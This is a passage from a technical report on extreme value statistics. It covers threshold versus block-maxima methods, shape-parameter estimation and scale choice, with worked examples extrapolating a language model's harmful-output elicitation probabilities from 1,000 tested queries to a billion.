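In practice the analyst would do worse, because a sample of 1,000 has only about one value above Q(1,000), so the threshold has to be lower. If the threshold is the level that 5% of normal values exceed, r′ is −0.20, and the matching GPD has an upper endpoint of 4.04 and gives 3.97 for Q(1 billion). A GPD fitted to the fifty or so values above this threshold would have a shape closer to zero, because the fit also depends on higher levels, but it would still start where r changes quickly.

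Hydrologists face the same problem with yearly rainfall maxima. Ignaccolo and Marani (2012), in *Metastatistics of Extreme Values and its Application in Hydrology*, report that many practitioners fit the Gumbel distribution, that several studies found that it underestimates extreme rainfall, and that Demetris Koutsoyiannis recommended the Fréchet distribution instead. Suppose wet-day rainfall has an engineers' Weibull tail, S(x) = exp(−x^0.7), and there are 100 wet days a year. At Q(100), r′ is 0.3/(0.7 × ln 100) = 0.093, so yearly maxima look mildly Fréchet although the limit is Gumbel. One wet day in 100,000 exceeds 32.8, which is roughly the 1,000-year level. Extrapolation from Q(100) gives 27.8 with the line and 35.5 with the GPD.

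Ignaccolo and Marani object that slow convergence to the Gumbel limit is no reason to fit a Fréchet distribution instead. In their simulations with mixtures of Weibull distributions, the Fréchet fit systematically overestimated levels with return periods of up to 1,000 years. But the Gumbel fit would underestimate them, and a cautious dam builder may prefer an overestimate.

A heavy tail does not by itself make convergence slow. The Cauchy distribution has ξ = 1, and its r′ at Q(1,000) is within 0.00001 of 1. The GPD matched at that point predicts Q(1 billion), which is 318 million, to within 0.01%.

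### Changing the scale of measurement

The speed of convergence also depends on the scale on which we measure the data. If X has survival function S(x) = exp(−x^τ), then X^τ has an exponential distribution, and its maxima approach the Gumbel limit very fast. Ignaccolo and Marani use this transformation for rainfall and note that without it even a sample of a million may not be enough.

Squaring the data speeds up convergence for distributions whose tails resemble the normal distribution's. In *On the distributional expansions of powered extremes from Maxwell distribution*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2020) studied the Maxwell distribution, which describes the speeds of molecules in a gas. If X follows this distribution, the error for the maximum of n values of X^t shrinks like 1/ln n for every positive power t except 2. For t = 2, it shrinks like 1/(ln n)² if the normalizing constants are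 also adjusted.

Squaring also reduces the error in the normal forecast, from 1.2 to 0.09. The graph of Q(n)² against ln n has slope 2·Q(n)·r(Q(n)), which is 1.836 at n = 1,000. Extending a straight line from there with that slope gives 9.550 + 1.836 × 13.816 = 34.91 for Q(1 billion)², so the forecast for Q(1 billion) is 5.91. For lognormal data, the analyst would take logarithms and then square them, which gives a forecast of e^5.91, or 368, against the true 403.

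Taking only the logarithm of lognormal data gives the normal problem again. On that scale, the line gives a forecast of e^7.19, or about 1,330, and the GPD gives e^5.54, or about 255. An analyst who did not know the distribution could therefore defend 112, 255, 582 or 1,330, depending on the scale and the formula. The limit theorem does not show which to choose, because the limiting ξ is 0 on both scales.

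### Which quantity goes to infinity

The limit theorem for excesses justifies extrapolating only by a fixed factor from a rising threshold. If m scores have been observed and n are still to come, the theorem covers the case where m grows and n/m stays fixed, but the company has a fixed m of 1,000 and a growing n.

*Progression* (Buriticá and Engelke, 2024) gives the guarantee for distributions without an upper endpoint. Suppose the threshold is exceeded with probability 1/m and the forecast level with probability 1/n. The GPD forecast divided by the true quantile approaches 1 as the threshold rises, as long as n/m stays bounded. Extrapolating further requires an assumption about how fast the excess distribution approaches the GPD. If the error shrinks like a power of 1/m, as it does for the Cauchy distribution, n/m can grow without restriction. If the error shrinks only like 1/ln m, as it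 does for the normal distribution, n/m can grow like a power of ln m, but the result does not cover growth like a power of m.

The next table shows each forecast divided by the true quantile. All the forecasts use the exact Q, r and r′ at sample size m.

| m | n | Normal, line | Normal, GPD | Lognormal, line | Lognormal, GPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 10⁹ | 1.20 | 0.92 | 0.28 | 1.45 |
| 10⁶ | 10¹² | 1.07 | 0.98 | 0.39 | 1.18 |
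| 10⁶ | 10¹⁸ | 1.18 | 0.93 | 0.12 | 2.03 |

From the first row to the second, m increases a thousandfold while n/m stays at a million. Every forecast improves, as the theorem implies. From the first row to the third, m also increases a thousandfold, but n = m³ in both rows, so the range of extrapolation grows with the sample. The normal forecasts barely improve, and both lognormal forecasts get worse.

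The errors for the normal distribution do not vanish as m grows. For large m, Q(m) is about √(2 ln m), so Q(m³) is about √3 Q(m). The line has slope 1/√(2 ln m) and extends 2 ln m along the horizontal axis, so it adds √(2 ln m) to Q(m), giving a forecast of about 2Q(m). The ratio of forecast to truth therefore approaches 2/√3, or about 1.155. With the local shape −1/(2 ln m), the same calculation gives a ratio of 0.94. For the lognormal, the ratio of the GPD forecast to the truth grows without bound as m increases.

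The approximation is even worse if m stays fixed as n grows. The GPD matched to the normal at Q(1,000) has an upper endpoint of 6.70, so its forecasts can never exceed that level, although about one normal value in 100 billion does. The lognormal GPD's forecast grows like n^0.215, while the true quantile grows more slowly than any power of n.

In *Approximation of high quantiles from intermediate quantiles* (2013), Cees de Valk proved that, for a tail with ξ = 0, the error of the limiting formula can become small relative to the distance extrapolated only if Q(n) eventually becomes almost linear in ln n. The normal quantile grows like √(ln n) and fails this condition. He proposed another assumption, that ln Q(n), as a function of ln n, follows a limiting curve when ln n is multiplied by a constant. According to *Approximation and estimation of very small probabilities of multivariate extreme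 events* (2015), this provides "a continuum of limits instead of just one" for tails with ξ = 0. It covers both the normal and the lognormal.

Convergence is also slow under the new assumption, which in its simplest version says that Q(n) is proportional to a power of ln n. For the normal distribution, the power is 1/2 in the limit, but its local value at n = 1,000 is 0.66. Extrapolating with that value multiplies Q(1,000) by 3^0.66 and gives 6.41 for Q(1 billion), which is about as far above the true value as the GPD forecast is below it.

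### The condition for a consistent forecast

Sampling error adds a second restriction. Suppose that the analyst estimates ξ from the k largest of m scores. In the threshold formula, the estimate appears as the exponent of kn/m, the expected number of future scores above the threshold. An error δ in ξ therefore multiplies the forecast for a power-law tail by about

(kn/m)^δ = exp(δ·ln(kn/m)).

Because δ is typically of order 1/√k, the relative error of the forecast is of order ln(kn/m)/√k, the rate that *High-Dimensional Extreme Quantile Regression* (2024) gives for models with a fixed number of variables. The standard condition for a consistent estimate, one whose relative error vanishes as m grows, is that k grows without limit, k/m shrinks to zero and

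ln(kn/m)/√k → 0.

Since ln k/√k tends to zero anyway, it is enough to require ln(n/m)/√k → 0, the form used in a proof in *On the Impact of Approximation Errors on Extreme Quantile Estimation* (2023). The bias from the limit approximation must also vanish. Statisticians use assumptions about the speed of convergence to control this bias and to compare the block-maxima and threshold methods.

The condition on sampling error is easy to satisfy in theory. If n = m³, then ln(n/m) = 2 ln m, so k only has to grow faster than (ln m)². For normal data, the ratio of 1.155 shows that the bias would remain even if ξ were known to be exactly 0.

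The condition is harder to meet with real sample sizes. *A Location-Invariant Estimator of Extremal Quantile Treatment Effects for Heavy-Tailed Distributions* (2026) calls the instability that comes with too few extreme observations "an inherent applicability boundary" of extrapolation. For the company, k = 50, m = 1,000 and n = one billion, so kn/m is 50 million and its logarithm is 17.7. Dividing by √50 gives 2.5, which is not small. For a power-law tail with ξ = 1, Hill's estimator has a standard error of 1/√50, so an error of one standard error in ξ multiplies or divides the forecast by e^2.5, or about 12. If ξ = 0.2, the factor is 1.65.

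If the company tested more queries and kept the top 5%, kn/m would stay at 50 million. Bringing the ratio log(kn/m)/√k down to 0.1 would then take about 31,000 excesses, which requires about 630,000 test queries. Lowering the threshold requires no new queries, but even if the company treated all 1,000 scores as excesses, the ratio would be 0.66, and a single GPD would have to describe every score from the smallest to the largest.

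## Do block maxima or threshold excesses make better use of the data?

According to theory developed in the last decade, whether block maxima or threshold excesses make better use of the data depends on how quickly each method's limit formula becomes accurate. Many statisticians assume that threshold excesses are more efficient, since the block-maxima method discards some extremes that would be useful for a long extrapolation.

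### The values that blocks discard

*Extreme Value Analysis for Finite, Multivariate and Correlated Systems* (2026) repeats the usual argument for thresholds, that a block contributes only its largest value while the threshold method uses every exceedance. Suppose the company divides its 1,000 scores into ten blocks of 100. Each block has probability 0.35 of containing none of the ten largest scores. An average of 6.5 blocks therefore contain at least one of them, so on average only 6.5 of the ten largest scores are block maxima.

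The other 3.5 maxima come from lower down. If we count down from the largest score, every block has appeared after about 29 scores on average, so the lowest of the ten maxima is typically around the 29th largest score.

The ten block maxima replace a few of the ten largest scores with lower ones, so they cover a wider range of levels. This helps in estimating ξ, which measures how the tail changes from one level to the next. A maximum of 4.9 also shows that the other 99 scores in its block are below 4.9.

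For a Fréchet limit with index α, the maximum-likelihood estimate of α from the r largest values in each of k blocks has variance α²/(k·Iᵣ), where I₁ = 1.64, I₂ = 2.79 and I₃ = 3.85. Each further value per block adds about 1 to Iᵣ. Hill's estimator, applied to the k largest values of the whole sample, has variance α²/k, so one block maximum gives about as much information about α as 1.64 threshold excesses.

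The number is π²/6, about 1.645, and it also applies to the scale of a Gumbel distribution, because taking logarithms turns Fréchet data into Gumbel data. It explains a rule that Cunnane stated in 1973, according to Ferreira and de Haan (2015) in *On the block maxima method in extreme value theory*. The rule is that, for ξ = 0, thresholds estimate a high quantile better than block maxima only if there are more than 1.65 times as many exceedances as blocks. In a large simulation study, Sofia Caires (2009) found that thresholds were more accurate once they supplied an average of two or more exceedances per block.

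### Bias, variance and the second-order parameter

Let n be the number of observed scores and k the number of extremes an analyst keeps. The block method uses k blocks of length n/k, and the threshold method uses the k largest scores, which lie above a threshold near Q(n/k). In both cases the variance of the estimated ξ is about v/k for some constant v. Raising k reduces the variance but increases the bias.

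The second-order parameter ρ, which is zero or negative, describes how fast the bias shrinks as n/k grows. The bias is roughly c·(n/k)^ρ for some constant c, so doubling the block length halves the bias if ρ = −1, while blocks must be four times as long to halve it if ρ = −1/2. By convention, ρ is −∞ when the limit formula is exact or the bias shrinks faster than any power, and 0 when the bias shrinks more slowly than any power.

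The mean squared error, which is the variance plus the squared bias, is then about

v/k + c²·(n/k)^(2ρ).

The best k makes the two terms similar in size. Leaving out the constants, 1/k = (n/k)^(2ρ), and solving for k gives

k = n^(−2ρ/(1−2ρ)).

The typical error is the square root of 1/k, or

n^(ρ/(1−2ρ)).

For ρ = −1, the best k grows like n^(2/3) and the error shrinks like n^(−1/3). As ρ decreases towards −∞, the rate at which the error shrinks approaches n^(−1/2), the rate for ordinary averages.

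The two methods can have different values of ρ for the same distribution. For thresholds, ρ comes from the tail quantile Q(t), where S = 1/t. For block maxima, it comes from the level V(t), where −ln F = 1/t, so the maximum of t values stays below V(t) with probability 1/e. Since −ln F = S + S²/2 + …, and S is about 1/t at these levels, −ln F and S differ by a relative amount of about 1/(2t). Switching methods therefore changes the approximation error by a term that shrinks like t^(−1).

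An error that shrinks more slowly than t^(−1) dominates this term, so ρ is the same for both methods whenever it is between −1 and 0. If one method has ρ below −1, the other usually has ρ = −1. The Cauchy distribution is an exception, with ρ = −2 for both methods, because when ξ = 1 the extra term is only a constant shift, which the location parameter absorbs.

Bücher and Zhou list ρ for many distributions. The next table uses their values and adds the best error rates.

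| Distribution | ξ | ρ for thresholds | ρ for block maxima | Best error, thresholds | Best error, block maxima |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on 0 to 1 | −1 | −∞ | −1 | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/3) |
| Fréchet, α = 4 | 1/4 | −1 | −∞ | n^(−1/3) | n^(−1/2) |
| Student's t, 4 degrees of freedom | 1/4 | −1/2 | −1/2 | n^(−1/4) | n^(−1/4) |
| Student's t, 20 degrees of freedom | 1/20 | −1/10 | −1/10 | n^(−1/12) | n^(−1/12) |
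| Normal | 0 | 0 | 0 | about 1/ln n | about 1/ln n |

Threshold excesses work better for uniform data, because they follow a GPD exactly at every threshold. (The rates in that row are for probability-weighted moments, since maximum likelihood isn't guaranteed to achieve them at ξ = −1.) Block maxima work better for Fréchet data, which follow a GEV distribution exactly even in blocks of one. The methods tie for the Student's t distributions in the table and for the normal distribution, but these distributions differ in how much more data it takes to halve the error. It takes four times as much at the rate n^(−1/2), eight times at n^(−1/3), 16 times at n^(−1/4) and 4,096 times at n^(−1/12).

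The difference between the methods can matter at ordinary sample sizes too. With 1,000 exponential scores, an analyst can treat every score as an excess over zero and estimate ξ with a standard error of 0.03. According to the leading terms of the theory, block maxima do best with about 125 blocks of eight scores, with a typical error of about 0.08. With 1,000 scores from a Gumbel distribution, block maxima do better. Blocks of one give an error of 0.02, while the best threshold keeps about 320 scores and gives an error of about 0.07.

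An analyst who knew that the scores were exponential or Gumbel would need neither method. The table is therefore little help in choosing between the methods for real data, unless the scores roughly follow one of these distributions.

### When both methods converge at the same rate

If ρ is the same for both methods, the constants v and c determine which has the smaller error. Ferreira and de Haan calculated them for probability-weighted moments, with ξ from −1 to 1/2 and ρ from −1 to 0. Dombry and Ferreira added maximum likelihood, for which the comparison covers ξ from −1/2 to 1/2. Throughout these ranges, block maxima have the lower variance at equal k, while threshold excesses have the smaller bias except at ρ = 0, where the biases are equal.

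Setting ξ = 0 and ρ = −1/2 in the formulas gives the figures below. The bias is in units of the approximation error at n/k, which is the same for both methods. The last two columns compare each combination, at its own best k, with maximum likelihood on threshold excesses.

| Method | Variance × k | Bias | Best k | Smallest mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds, maximum likelihood | 1.00 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
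| Block maxima, maximum likelihood | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 1.11 |
| Block maxima, weighted moments | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 1.12 |
| Thresholds, weighted moments | 1.33 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 1.39 |

With 50 extremes, maximum likelihood estimates ξ with a standard error of 0.10 from block maxima and 0.14 from threshold excesses. But the threshold method can use 2.3 times as many extremes before the bias becomes too large, which slightly more than makes up for its higher variance at equal sample size. Dombry and Ferreira found that maximum likelihood on threshold excesses has the smallest optimal error of the four combinations of method and estimator throughout the range they studied.

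The choice of estimator can matter more than the choice between block maxima and threshold excesses. An analyst who uses probability-weighted moments would usually do better with block maxima. Ferreira and de Haan found that threshold excesses can have the smaller optimal error with this estimator only when ξ is above about 0.2, and whether they do depends on ρ. Hydrologists often use probability-weighted moments and find values of ξ near zero, so they have a reasonable case for using yearly maxima.

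All these comparisons assume the best k, which depends on the unknown distribution. For this reason Belzile and Davison (2026), in *How long should a block be?*, consider such results "of theoretical interest but limited practical value". An 11% difference in mean squared error is also small compared with the increase that a badly chosen k can cause.

### Sliding blocks

The comparison so far uses disjoint blocks, whose boundaries are arbitrary. The first block of 100 could just as well start at the second score. Sliding blocks use every run of 100 consecutive scores, so 1,000 scores give 901 overlapping blocks instead of ten disjoint ones.

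The twelve scores from the beginning of the report form three disjoint blocks of four, with maxima 5.9, 4.9 and 3.7. They also form nine sliding blocks of four, whose maxima are 5.9 four times, 4.9 three times, and 3.0 and 3.7 once each. With sliding blocks, a score is counted once for each block in which it is the largest. The score 4.6 still never appears, because every block of four that contains it also contains 4.9 or 5.9.

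Since neighbouring blocks share most of their scores, 901 maxima are much less informative than 901 independent ones. *A Sliding Blocks Estimator for the Extremal Index* (2008) showed that sliding blocks still typically estimate the distribution of a block maximum with a smaller variance than disjoint blocks, even for independent data. *Asymptotics for sliding blocks estimators of rare events* (2020) proved for a broad class of statistics that the large-sample variance is never greater with sliding blocks. In effect, the analyst averages over all possible positions of the block boundaries.

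Bücher and Segers (2017), in *Inference for heavy tailed stationary time series based on sliding blocks*, calculated the gain for Fréchet limits. They fitted the distribution as if the overlapping maxima were independent, which still gives valid estimates, although the usual standard errors would be wrong. With n/r as the number of disjoint blocks of length r, the variance of the estimated α is

- 0.608·α²/(n/r) for disjoint blocks;
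- 0.495·α²/(n/r) for sliding blocks.

The variance falls by more than 18%, equivalent to having 23% more data, and the bias does not change. This reduction is the same whatever the dependence between successive observations. For α = 1, the variance of the estimated 100-block return level falls by 12%, and that of the 10,000-block level by 15%. In simulations, the estimates also varied less with the block length.

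Bücher and Segers proved this only for Fréchet limits. If the variance fell by the same proportion at ξ = 0, the 11% advantage of thresholds in the last table would almost disappear.

Applied researchers have begun to use sliding blocks by default. *Design-Life Levels for Environmental Extremes* (2025) uses them in a procedure for estimating the levels that structures must withstand. Because overlapping blocks give dependent maxima, the procedure resamples long stretches of the record to estimate the uncertainty.

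### Keeping more than the maximum

The r-largest method with r = 2 also uses some of the discarded values. For independent data with a Fréchet limit, it reduces the variance of the estimate of α by 41%, from 0.608 to 0.358 in the same units. Halving the block length and keeping only the maxima would reduce the variance further, to 0.304, but would increase the bias. Bücher and Haufs (2025), in *Extreme Value Analysis based on Blockwise Top-Two Order Statistics*, gave an example in which the bias at a given block length was about the same with two values as with one.

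They also found that, for time series, the usual joint density generally makes the estimate of α converge to the wrong number, because it assumes independent values. Bücher and Haufs corrected this by estimating how often a high value occurs on its own. With the correction, the top-two estimator of α had a lower variance than block maxima alone in every model of dependence they considered, for both disjoint and sliding blocks. The variance of the scale estimate was lower only when dependence was fairly weak. In their simulations, the corrected method usually gave better estimates of return levels.

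*A hybrid-Hill estimator enabled by heavy-tailed block maxima* (2025) combines the two approaches differently, for positive ξ. It applies Hill's estimator to only the highest block maxima, for example the top 25%. Low maxima then have no influence on the estimate of ξ, so the blocks do not have to be long enough for the limit theorem to hold within each one. The paper reports large gains in estimating positive ξ.

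### How long a block should be

Belzile and Davison calculated how much wider confidence intervals become when an analyst who is unsure about the block length chooses long blocks, although shorter ones would have been good enough. If monthly maxima already follow a GEV distribution exactly, yearly maxima have the same ξ but there are only a twelfth as many of them, so the confidence interval for ξ is √12, or about 3.5, times as wide. For the level that one monthly maximum in 20 exceeds, the interval is only 1.25 to 1.4 times as wide, because this level lies within the range of the yearly maxima.

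Their overall measure of efficiency for all three parameters is m^(−(1+2ξ/3)) when only the largest of every m maxima is used instead of all m. For m = 12 it is 1/12 if ξ = 0, about 1/17 if ξ = 0.2 and about 1/9 if ξ = −0.2. Discarding the lower values reduces efficiency less when the tail has an endpoint (ξ < 0), because the largest value then contains more of the information.

Belzile and Davison therefore recommend the shortest blocks that give stable results, and they propose a test to find them. They divide the short-block maxima into groups of m and fit the data twice. The first fit assumes that the largest value in each group follows the rule for longer blocks, and the second allows it to have different parameters. If the second fit is much better, that suggests the blocks are too short.

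One of their examples uses 921 daily wind gusts from a weather station in southern California, measured in January and on 1 February between 1996 and 2026. The highest was 92 miles per hour. With one-day blocks, the fitted distribution of the 50-year maximum predicted speeds far above this record. Two-day blocks also gave a very spread-out forecast, while longer blocks gave lower forecasts that were roughly similar to each other.

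### Which data suit which method

Many historical records of rivers and rainfall contain only the yearly maximum, so the block-maxima method is the only option for them. Yearly blocks are also convenient when the data have seasons, because each block contains one winter and one summer.

In dependent data, extremes tend to cluster, which raises the variance of threshold estimates, while the maxima of long blocks are nearly independent. Bücher and Zhou recommend choosing the method according to the quantity being estimated. Block maxima directly estimate the level that a year's highest value will exceed once in a century, and threshold excesses do the same for the level that a single day's value exceeds with a given probability. Using either method for the other quantity also requires estimating how strongly the extremes cluster.

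Blocks of length m can be used to forecast the maximum of the next m observations without conversion to another block length. Moriyama (2021), in *Parametric and nonparametric probability distribution estimators of sample maximum*, found that the error of this approach shrinks more slowly the closer ξ is to zero. He compared it with a simpler method, which smooths the empirical distribution function and raises it to the power m, using samples of up to 4,096 values and m up to 512. For Pareto data, the simpler method was more accurate when m was large or the tail was light. The theory requires m to be small compared with the sample size, so the results don't support using the simpler method beyond the range of the data.

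Independently sampled queries have no natural blocks. If the company shuffled its 1,000 scores, different scores would share a block and the block-maxima estimate of ξ would change, but the threshold estimate would not.

A block method can avoid this arbitrariness by using every possible set of 100 scores as a block, whether or not the scores are consecutive. In simulations by Bücher and Haufs, this "all block maxima" estimator was usually less accurate than their top-two method, but in some time series models it estimated the shape better at its best block length. With 1,000 scores, the largest is the maximum of 10% of all possible blocks of 100, the tenth largest of 3.9% and the 29th largest of 0.5%. The method is therefore close to a threshold method in which a score's weight falls gradually with its rank instead of dropping to zero at a cutoff.

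## What does the shape parameter imply when thousands of risk scores are extrapolated to billions of queries?

Before estimating ξ, the company has to choose a scale for the risk score. It could fit the GPD to the elicitation probability p, to ln p, or to another increasing function of p. As with the lognormal data earlier, this choice affects ξ and can greatly change a long extrapolation.

### The same waves on two scales

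An increasing transformation preserves the order of the queries. If one query in n has p above Q(n), then one query in n has ln p above ln Q(n), so true tail quantiles carry over exactly from one scale to another. Fitted quantiles generally do not, because a GPD on one scale is usually not a GPD on another.

*Accounting for choice of measurement scale in extreme value modeling* (Wadsworth, Tawn and Jonathan, 2010) gives an example from the North Sea. Engineers who design offshore platforms need the extremes of both wave height and the drag force on the platform, which is proportional to the square of the height. The researchers fitted the GEV distribution to weekly maxima of the height and, separately, of its square. For the height, ξ was −0.12 (95% confidence interval −0.17 to −0.06) and the 100-year level was 14.66 metres. For the square, ξ was 0.11 (0.04 to 0.19) and the 100-year level,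 converted back to height, was 16.27 metres. The waves therefore seem to have an upper limit when the height is modelled directly, but no limit when its square is modelled.

The von Mises function r = S/f explains the difference. Suppose that Y = g(X), where g is smooth and increasing. The survival function has the same value at x and at g(x), but the density of Y at g(x) is f(x)/g′(x), so r for Y is g′(x)·r(x). Differentiating with respect to y gives

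local shape of Y = r′(x) + r(x)·g″(x)/g′(x).

When g(x) = x², g″/g′ is 1/x, so the local shape rises by r(x)/x, the ratio of the local scale to the level. A ratio of 23% would account for the gap between the two wave estimates.

The difference remains in the limit only in the Fréchet domain. Wadsworth and colleagues prove that if the limiting ξ of positive data is zero or negative, taking a power or logarithm leaves it unchanged, because r(x)/x tends to zero. In the Fréchet domain r(x)/x tends to ξ, so raising the data to the power λ multiplies ξ by λ, and taking logarithms reduces it to 0, as for the Pareto distribution earlier. Jean Pachebat uses this effect in *Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching*, taking logarithms of heavy-tailed data before training a generative model and reversing the step afterwards.

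### From the probability to the elicitation score

Jones and colleagues extrapolate on a scale that they call the elicitation score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

The score ψ = −log(−log p) rises from −2.63 at p = 10⁻⁶ to 0.37 at p = 0.5 and 4.60 at p = 0.99, and has no upper bound. Every forecast of ψ therefore converts back to a valid probability, p = exp(−e^(−ψ)). Unlike a power or a logarithm of p, this transformation moves the upper endpoint from 1 to infinity, so it can change a negative limiting ξ.

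Suppose that ψ has an exponential tail with scale β, so that P(ψ > x) = C·e^(−x/β) for large x. For a small positive y, ln p exceeds −y exactly when ψ exceeds −ln y, and therefore

P(ln p > −y) = C·y^(1/β).

This is a GPD tail for ln p with endpoint 0 and ξ = −β. Close to p = 1, −ln p is almost equal to 1 − p, so p itself has ξ = −β with endpoint 1. If β = 0.2, halving the distance to 1 makes queries within that distance 2⁵ = 32 times rarer.

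The log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), have a limiting shape parameter ξ of 0, because they are almost equal to −ln(1 − p), and hence to ψ, when p is close to 1.

Far below 1 the scales behave differently. For β = 0.2, the rule for the local shape gives the following values.

| p | ψ | ln p | Log-odds | p itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 0 | −0.20 | −0.20 | 2.56 |
| 0.001 | 0 | −0.20 | −0.20 | 1.18 |
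| 0.5 | 0 | −0.20 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| 0.99 | 0 | −0.20 | 0.00 | −0.20 |

An analyst who fitted the GPD to p near 10⁻⁶ would therefore find an extremely heavy tail, although the limiting ξ is −0.2.

However, small errors in ψ become large relative errors in p when p is very small. A small change in ψ changes ln p by that amount times |ln p|, as Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point out in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* for errors in the fitted line. An error of 0.1 in ψ changes p by about 7% when p is 0.5, but by a factor of about four when p is 10⁻⁶.

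### A power law that has to break

Fitting a straight line to ln p seems natural, because elicitation probabilities span many orders of magnitude. If ln p has an exponential tail with mean excess ξ, then p has a power-law tail with shape ξ, and

Q(n) = Q(m)·(n/m)^ξ,

where m is the number of tested queries. Let the one-in-m value of p be 10⁻³ and let ξ be 0.5. Each hundredfold increase in n then multiplies p by ten, so the forecast reaches 1 at n = 10⁶·m. For the company's 1,000 queries, that is exactly one billion. Beyond this point the formula gives probabilities above 1, so the true tail must bend away from the power law somewhere before it.

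The forecast depends heavily on the tail's curvature. Three curves can agree in value and slope at n = m, where p = 10⁻³, and still give very different forecasts if each is a straight line in ln n on a different scale. At n = 10⁶·m, the line for ln p gives p = 1, the line for the log-odds gives 0.50, and the line for ψ gives 0.08. Within the sample the curves are almost indistinguishable. For example, at the level that one query in 100 exceeds, the first two give p = 0.00032 and the third gives 0.00029.

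### From 1,000 queries to a billion

Suppose the company fits the GPD to ψ. In this invented example, ten of its 1,000 queries lie above the 99th percentile, where p is 10⁻⁶, and the fitted scale is σ = 0.2.

A few hundred sampled responses per query are too few to measure such small probabilities. The company would need to compute the probability of a fixed harmful sentence, or use a method like the one in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* by Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026). They sample from a copy of the model steered towards harmful answers, then reweight the responses by how likely the original model was to produce them. With 500 responses per query, they could estimate probabilities of about 10⁻⁴.

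The forecast for a billion queries takes four steps.

1. At the threshold, −ln p = 13.82, so u = −ln 13.82 = −2.626.
2. The expected number of future queries above the threshold is nζ = 10⁹ × 0.01 = 10⁷.
3. The extrapolation formula gives Q(n) = −2.626 + 0.2 × [(10⁷)^ξ − 1]/ξ on the ψ scale. For ξ = 0, the fraction becomes ln 10⁷ = 16.12, and Q(n) = 0.598.
4. Converting back gives p = exp(−e^(−0.598)) = exp(−0.550) = 0.58.

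The next table repeats the calculation for other shapes and for fewer queries.

| Shape ξ of ψ | p at one in 1,000 | p at one in a million | p at one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.00005 | 0.0006 | 0.0008 |
| −0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.016 | 0.06 |
| 0 | 0.00016 | 0.11 | 0.58 |
| 0.1 | 0.0003 | 0.51 | 0.995 |
| 0.3 | 0.0008 | 0.9993 | 1, to about 35 decimal places |

Changing ξ from −0.1 to 0.1 raises p by a factor of 2.5 at the edge of the sample, but p is negligible in both cases. At a billion queries, the same change takes the worst query from usually failing to produce the harmful behaviour to almost always producing it.

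On this scale the sign of ξ also determines whether p has a ceiling below 1. With ξ = −0.1 the fitted ψ ends at −2.626 + 0.2/0.1 = −0.626, so p cannot exceed about 0.15 however many queries there are. With ξ = −0.3 the ceiling is 0.0008. An exponential tail (ξ = 0) has no ceiling, and 1 − p shrinks like a power of n. With a positive ξ, 1 − p shrinks faster than any power of n, and 1/(1 − p) has a tail like the 1/ln x example, too heavy for its maxima to have any GEV limit.

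### Ten scores and a choice of ξ

Ten excesses are too few to distinguish the rows of this table. Drees, Ferreira and de Haan (2004), in *On maximum likelihood estimation of the extreme value index*, proved the standard error formula (1 + ξ)/√k under general conditions. For ten excesses and ξ = 0, it gives 0.32, so every ξ in the table, from −0.3 to 0.3, is within one standard error of zero.

The errors in σ partly offset the errors in ξ. When the true ξ is 0, the covariance that Drees and colleagues derived implies that an estimate of ξ that is 0.32 too high comes with a scale estimate that is 32% too low on average. Even with this offset, the forecast is 0.002 if ξ is one standard error too low and practically 1 if it is one standard error too high, when the true value is 0.58. With 400 excesses, which would take 40,000 scored queries at the same threshold, the forecast still ranges from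 0.09 to 0.99 at two standard errors. The normal approximation is rough for ten excesses, but this hardly matters when the interval already covers nearly every possible answer.

Jones and colleagues assume that ξ is zero on the ψ scale instead of estimating it. Drees and colleagues note that the maximum-likelihood estimate is almost never exactly 0. It equals 0 only when the mean squared excess is exactly twice the square of the mean excess.

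The assumption implies that −ln Q(n) is a power law in n, where Q(n) is the one-in-n level of p. With σ = 0.2, each tenfold increase in n divides −ln Q(n) by 10^0.2 = 1.58, so it falls from 13.8 at n = 100 to 8.7 at 1,000, 5.5 at 10,000 and 0.55 at a billion. The researchers justify this form by analogy with language model training, in which the average negative log-probability of the words in a test text falls roughly as a power of the computation used. Searching n queries for the highest p is also a kind of optimization, so they suggest that −ln p for the best query might fall in the same way. The analogy makes a power law plausible but doesn't establish it, and the limit theorem would allow any other ξ.

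As in the earlier normal and lognormal forecasts, a straight line tends to forecast too high a value if the tail is lighter than exponential and too low a value if it is heavier. If ψ is normally distributed, with the same value and local scale at the one-in-100 level as in the example, its local shape there is −0.13. The true p at a billion queries is then 0.14, while the straight line gives 0.58 and a GPD with the local shape gives 0.03.

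Even if the tail were exactly exponential, the forecast would still have random error. The slope of a line fitted to ten scores has a standard error of about a third of its value, and changing σ by a third in either direction moves the forecast from 0.58 to 0.20 or 0.83. The usual least-squares line is also biased. It places the highest of m scores at the level that one value in m + 1 exceeds, but on a logarithmic scale the highest score lies farther out on average. According to Schwarzer and Niekum, the same is true to a lesser extent of the next few scores, so the line is too steep on average and the forecast tends to be too high.

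### The failures that the worst query leaves out

The worst score does not measure how many harmful responses users will receive. If the model answers each of n queries once, the expected number of failures is the sum of their elicitation probabilities, which on average is

n × (mean of p).

Analysts can estimate the mean failure rate without extreme value theory. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) does this by generating 9,000 responses per model to 90 prompts, averaging the prompts' failure rates, and multiplying the average by the expected number of queries. This works if the sample represents the queries that cause most of the failures, which depends on the shape of the tail.

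When queries are ranked by rarity, those between the one-in-N and one-in-10N levels make up a share 0.9/N of all queries. If p follows a power law with shape ξ over this range, then p grows by a factor of 10^ξ from one such band to the next, while the number of queries falls by a factor of ten. Each band therefore contributes 10^(ξ−1) times as much to the mean of p as the band before it.

- For ξ = 0.5, each rarer band contributes about a third as much, so common queries dominate the mean.
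- For ξ = 1, all bands contribute equally.
- For ξ = 1.5, each rarer band contributes about three times as much, so rare queries dominate.

If ξ is 1 or more, the mean is finite only because the power law stops holding before p reaches 1, and the size of the mean depends on the value of p at which that happens.

In the next table, p is 10⁻⁶ at the one-in-100 level and follows a power law until it reaches 1. The failure counts are for one billion queries and include only failures from the riskiest 1%.

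| Shape ξ of p | p at one in a billion | Expected failures | Share from queries rarer than one in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.003 | 20 | 32% |
| 1 | 1 | 150 | 85% |
| 1.5 | 1 | 3,000 | 99% |

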